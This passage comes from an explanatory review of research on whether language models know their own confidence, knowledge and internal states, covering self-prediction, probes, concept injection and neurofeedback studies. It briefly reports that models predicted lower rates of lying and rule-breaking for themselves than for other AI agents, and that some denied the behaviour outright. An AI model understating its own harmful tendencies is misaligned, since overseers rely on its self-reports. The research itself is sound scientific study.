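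These gains carry over to new subjects better than Park and colleagues' do, but a faithful model may still not know its limits. A model that wrongly gives 1517 as the date of the Battle of Lepanto every time, and says it is certain, is perfectly faithful because its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also measured how well internal confidence matched accuracy, using a score on which lower is better. The feedback improved this score from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama, but ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Llama's further, to 0.20. The feedback therefore made Llama's stated confidence more faithful, but left its internal confidence less well matched to accuracy than ordinary training did.

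### How do people compare?

Researchers have rarely given people the same tests of self-knowledge that they give models. Park and colleagues say that models remain below human standards even on simple facts, but they don't report how people scored on their questions. Ackerman suspects that people have a better sense of whether they know a fact than of whether they can solve a problem, a difference he didn't find in models. He bases this suspicion on introspection and lists human versions of his games as future work.

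Existing direct comparisons between models and people have mixed results. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that commercial models were better than people at separating their right answers from their wrong ones on some tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games. Those experiments tended to use fewer than 50 questions, so a few lucky predictions could change the result. In Cash and colleagues' study, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done, but the models struggled to do so. GPT models also largely failed to predict what they would later remember, a standard task in research on human memory, though newer models may do better.

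Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition. They propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting what percentage of people each system outperforms. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

Even if people and models were asked identical questions, the conditions would differ slightly. Park and colleagues could ask a model whether it knew an answer and then ask it the question in a new conversation, with no record of its earlier reply. A person who has just said that she knows where David Soul comes from will remember saying so, and may try harder to think of the city.

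## Do models' reports about themselves come from access to their own states?

A chatbot may correctly predict that it would give up a right answer if a user objected. But it may have learned this from its training text, as any reader of that text could. An accurate self-report therefore doesn't show where the report came from. Researchers can learn more by comparing the model with an outside observer who has the same information, or by changing something inside the model while leaving the text it reads unchanged. Both methods have produced results that look like introspection, but better controls have undermined some of these results.

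### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own responses in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's responses. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, although both had been trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

The model may have gained its advantage over an observer by simulating itself. If researchers ask for the second letter of the answer it would give to "What is the capital of Peru?", the model can work out "Lima" internally and report "i", while an observer would have to work out what a different model would answer. Simulation would also explain why models failed on some questions about their long responses, which they probably can't work out before writing the first word. Models had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up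 questions would sway them, and the training didn't clearly improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

Simulating oneself is different from observing oneself. A woman who wants to know whether she would laugh at a joke can tell it to herself. This gives her an advantage over her friends, but she finds out by reacting to the joke, not by inspecting her sense of humour.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a similar advantage in 21 open models without training them for the task. They chose grammar and word prediction because the probabilities a model assigns to text directly measure what it has learned. For example, one model might assign "the big red bus" a probability a thousand times that of "the red big bus", while a nearly identical model assigns it only ten times the probability. If models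 have access to their own probabilities, each model's answers about which phrase is better should match its own probabilities more closely than the other model's. The researchers found no sign of such access. Models may be able to simulate themselves but not do so until they are trained to, which would reconcile this result with the earlier one.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on behaviour such as discriminating, lying under pressure and breaking rules during long tasks. In one of nine evaluations, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

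| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | A separate analyst model, about the model | 0.28 |
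| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

More information led to better predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The most capable models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was on harmful behaviour, where models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

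Some of this failure may come from models denying the behaviour rather than not knowing about it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection, whatever the subject, so its predictions couldn't show which subjects made it more likely to give in. When models only had to choose which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

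A model also can't demonstrate special knowledge of itself on tasks where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in ability across subjects was specific to each model, compared with about 97% in tests of following a policy during a long task. A model therefore had far more to know about itself in the long tasks. But the models saw only how each task began, so they may have failed to show such knowledge because the rest was hard to foresee.

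These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's description of how it will behave. They are weaker evidence about whether it has access to its present states, because a model can't detect at one moment a tendency to give in across hundreds of conversations. People often have to learn their own tendencies from experience too.

### Whose activity predicts the mistakes?

Whether a model is about to answer correctly is closer to a present state. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes to predict this from a model's internal activity as it read the question. They then tried to predict the same model's success from another model's activity. If a model's own activity contains private information about whether it knows the answer, that activity should give better predictions than the other model's.

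On complete sets of questions, a probe of a model's own internal states generally didn't predict that model's success better than a probe of another model's states. But this comparison is misleading because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. If two models get the same result, right or wrong, on 80 of 100 questions, a probe that predicts one model's success well will also predict the other's well, even if each model has private information about itself.

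The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. For factual questions, a model's own activity now gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but for mathematics it gave no advantage. This makes sense because a hard equation looks hard to any competent reader, while whether a model has learned the date of an obscure battle depends on its own training.

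This is good evidence that models contain some information about their own knowledge that an outsider lacks, but the advantage is small. Because the researchers used a probe to extract the information, the experiment doesn't show that the model can use it or put it into words.

### Describing trained-in habits

Another approach is to train a model to have a new habit and see whether it can describe that habit. For example, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency when asked, according to Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

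Training a model on risky bets could make it gamble more and, separately, make it more likely to describe itself with words such as "bold". The description would then be accurate, but it would stay the same if researchers removed the gambling habit and left the change in vocabulary. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) calls this problem "causal bypassing", a term it takes from Morris and Plunkett.

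Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models for a connection between their habits and their reports about those habits. They trained models to choose products for 100 fictitious people, each with randomly generated preferences. To score a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, for example, the researchers multiplied each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, by the weight he gives it, and added the results. If he gives noise a weight of −80 and capacity a weight of 40, a machine with noise 0.9 and capacity 1 scores −72 + 40 = −32, while one with noise 0.3 and capacity 0.2 scores −24 + 8 = −16. The model should choose the second, quieter machine because its score is higher.

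During training, the model saw only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have worked them out by common sense. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at two points in its training.

| Correlation between | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices and the preferences it was meant to learn | 0.82 | 0.92 |
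| The weights it reported and those implied by its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before its reports of how it was choosing became accurate. Smaller versions of Qwen3 also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate.

How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where it stores them. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. In models that reported inaccurately, the components that mattered most for choosing were at layer 49 and those that mattered most for reporting were at layer 38. In models that reported accurately, both were at layer 38. If a model stores a preference too late in the sequence, the earlier layers that produce the report may be unable to use it. When the researchers trained only the early layers of a smaller Qwen3 model, its reports became much more accurate.

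The overlap makes causal bypassing less likely, because the choices and the reports seem to rely on the same stored preferences. But the researchers asked about Samsa's preferences, so the model may have learned a fact about a character rather than about itself. Still, nobody had stated that fact to the model, so the model had to recover it from whatever controlled its choices.

### Noticing an injected concept

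Concept injection allows researchers to change a model's state without training it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used roughly this procedure on Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He asked the model to "Tell me about" a word such as "bread" and recorded its internal activity just before it replied.
2. He subtracted the average activity for other words. The remainder was a pattern, v, that stood for bread.
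3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.
4. On some trials, he added the pattern to one of the model's layers, so that its activity h became h + αv, where α sets the strength. He continued to add it while the model replied.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement about order, a model that wrote about an injected concept, such as bread, for no apparent reason might have passed by inferring from its own words that something was wrong.

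Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. When the injection was too weak, the model usually failed to detect it, and when it was too strong, the model rambled about the concept. Sometimes the model reported detecting nothing, but its response still showed the concept's influence. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought but added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

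Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The patterns might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, which it could do by claiming to detect it. He therefore told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded 18% of the time.

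Success depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had detected the concept. VentureBeat quotes him as saying the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because Claude had never encountered such a task in training.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the conversation as if Claude had written it. When he asked Claude whether it had meant to write the word, Claude called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activity before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference in Claude's answers must have come from the earlier activity. Models can easily treat another model's conversation as their own, but this result suggests that they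 sometimes use more than the transcript to judge whether they meant to write something.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither model did so in trials without an injection, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

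The models were much worse at naming the concept, and neither was correct more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than words related to the concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. For example, they might have guessed "cello" when "violin" was injected.

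Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think correct guesses happen because the injected pattern makes the model more likely to write the concept's name. Two further experiments support this. When they stopped the injection before the model replied, it named the concept far less often. When they inserted the concept earlier in the conversation, as if the model had written it, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection rose by at most 11.4.

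This resembles how the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson explained their shoppers, who preferred the stockings on the right and then invented reasons. A person may correctly notice a change in herself and still be wrong about what it is. This also limits what we can conclude when a model names the right concept. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) matched Lindsey's 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, but the injected pattern may have produced some of the correct answers by influencing the model's words.

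A model may answer yes when asked about an injected thought without having detected it. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection just as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received one. They therefore looked more closely at settings where the two rates differed. In one of these, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injection, so it seems to detect some injections, but fewer than the highest figures suggest. In small models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* finds that stronger injections make the models more likely to answer yes in general, rather than better at detecting injections.

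Other models may detect more than they report. When Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the ratio fell in the last layers. *Latent Introspection* describes a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which denied injections made earlier in a conversation. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

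### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Features they call "evidence carriers" respond to an injection. Different concepts activate different carriers, but all the carriers suppress a common set of "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. A familiar name turns off Claude's default refusal to answer a question in a similar way. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, as we would expect from Lederman and Mahowald's results.

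The circuit does more than push the model towards yes. Suppose the researchers inject the pattern for bread minus the pattern for justice, and then the reverse. If a single direction in the model's activity controlled the answer, only one of these injections could lead to a yes. But for pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both did in 23.3% of cases.

After initial training, Gemma can't detect injections. It reports one about 40% of the time, whether or not there is one. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The subject of those answers hardly mattered, so the ability seems to have been a by-product of that training.

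Later training may also hide a model's access to its own states. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusals, its detection rate for the injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the change had only made Gemma more likely to claim inner states, the two rates should have risen by similar amounts. Gemma apparently had information about the injections that its tendency to refuse kept out of its answers.

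### Altered activity or altered text?

Singh and colleagues asked whether models that report an injection are responding specifically to their internal states or to anything unusual. They added a condition in which they left the model's activity untouched but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could choose only between "injected thought" and "no intervention", they often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. With three options, Llama did little better than chance, mostly choosing "injected thought", while Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen2.5 72B rarely reported any intervention.

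Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting irregularities in general, which is a serious problem for the claim that models know a change came from inside. But their test has a weakness. The instruction to be obsessed was in the prompt, where any reader could have identified it as text. A model that gets even this case wrong may have misunderstood the question or may strongly prefer one option, and in either case its answers are weak evidence about its access to internal states.

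The experiment also didn't include Claude Opus 4.1, whose activity outsiders can't alter. To test whether Claude models confuse injected concepts with text, Lindsey had injected an unrelated word while they read a sentence. The models could often report the word when he asked about their thoughts, and still copy the sentence correctly when he asked for that. This shows that the injection didn't simply make them misread the sentence, but he didn't ask them to distinguish a change to the prompt from a change to their activity.

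### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, a person watches a display that changes with some pattern of their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks. By trial and error, people can learn to make the circle larger without knowing which pattern controls it.

Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2025. They gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and labeled each one 0 or 1 based on the model's internal activity. They then showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did considerably better than chance, and they concluded that models can monitor their own activity.

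The labels may have been predictable from the sentences alone. In one version, the researchers had built the labelling rule from activity that separated morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A model could therefore predict the label from whether an action was kind or cruel, as any human reader could. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by assigning moral labels at random before building the rule. The new labels still depended on the model's activity but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

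In another version, the labels came from the main ways the model's activity varied between sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier with access only to the input before the model processed it, and the classifier generally did as well as the model.

They found the same problem in a related experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who tested whether models could predict the strength of their own competing "beliefs" when there were two. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might read a passage claiming that the capital is Rome. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the strength of its learned belief 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the names involved was right 50% of the time, and always choosing the most common label would have been right 42% of the time.

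These controls remove the evidence for access, but they don't show that access is impossible. An arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers may have no meaning to the model. People can't report the firing of an arbitrary set of neurons either, but they may still know that they are hungry.

Ji-An and colleagues also claimed that models could *control* their activity, because a model asked to imitate one of the labels produced more of the matching activity. But a model could do this just by writing a kind sentence. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by telling models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while maximising a score from 0 to 100. They didn't tell the models what the score measured, such as how positive the sentence was according to the model's internal activity. In a second condition they reversed the score, and in a third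 they gave random scores.

In the main test of positive and negative sentences, the activity became more positive over time in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. The researchers therefore compared the conditions at the end of the session, across four models, three sets of sentences, five layers and two measures. In 45 of the 120 comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in the direction expected from control. But all the effects were small, and many came from one small Qwen model.

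Even these effects might not show that the model controls its activity. Suppose its activity on a neutral sentence scores as 60% positive. The model will then see scores of about 60 in one condition and 40 in the other, and reading higher scores might make its activity more positive. A fair check would be to show another model the same scores, with no connection to that second model's activity.

Lindsey found a clearer kind of control. When he told Claude to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, its internal activity contained more of the pattern for aquariums than when he told it not to think about them. But the prompt named the target, so Claude could follow the instruction as it would any other and didn't have to discover anything about its internal activity.

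### Training models to report their states

Models that don't report a state on their own can sometimes learn to. Singh and colleagues describe work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that a model trained this way reached a d′ of 5.15 on patterns it hadn't seen in training. A model that detected 99.5% of injections and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the other trials would have about the same score.

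But a trained model may have learned only that one task. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injects a pattern associated with pain, which changes the model's behaviour and can still be detected in the activity that produces its answer. The model can be trained to name the pattern without error, but before that training it reports the pattern no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore affect what a model does, and be available to report, without the model reporting it. These results don't show whether the model feels anything.

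In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models to report states that occur in ordinary use. Some models send each piece of text to a few of many small networks, called experts. Geiping asks the model which expert a particular layer ranked highest for a particular word. Researchers can check the answer exactly, and with 256 experts, a random guess would be right less than 0.4% of the time. He also asks how spread out the model's predictions were, and answering that is closer to knowing how uncertain the model is. He reports that models can learn several such tasks without losing other abilities.

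He compares this to proprioception, the sense that tells people where their limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection, whose reports nobody can check as directly. Some of these states may still be predictable from the text, for example if one expert usually handles punctuation. So to show privileged access, a trained model would have to answer more accurately than an outside model trained on the same questions.

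### Is detecting a disturbance introspection?

Lindsey concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their own states, though it is "highly unreliable". Lederman and Mahowald accept that the ability is real but think models can detect only that something has happened. Singh and colleagues think the evidence is insufficient, because even the circuit in Gemma might detect anomalies as part of ordinary processing rather than monitor that processing.

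*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. It counts detecting a change as introspective access if the change causes the report without acting through the model's own written words, and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. Some models probably meet that standard in injection experiments, but nobody has yet shown that they meet Singh and colleagues' standard.

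The disagreement is only partly about the word. Suppose a woman feels that something is wrong with her but can't say what. If she feels this only when she has a fever, she has learned something about her body, however vague. If she also feels it whenever the room is hot, she can't tell from the feeling whether the heat is in her or in the room. Gemma's ability to detect an injection would be more like self-knowledge if Gemma could also tell an injection from a strange prompt.

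Detecting anomalies would also help little with many ordinary mistakes. A model that mistakenly learned 1517 as the date of the Battle of Lepanto can recall it without any disturbance in its activity. Ashuach and colleagues cite a finding by Chi and colleagues that models' internal states look the same when they retrieve false information as when they retrieve true information, though their own result for factual questions suggests that this isn't always so.
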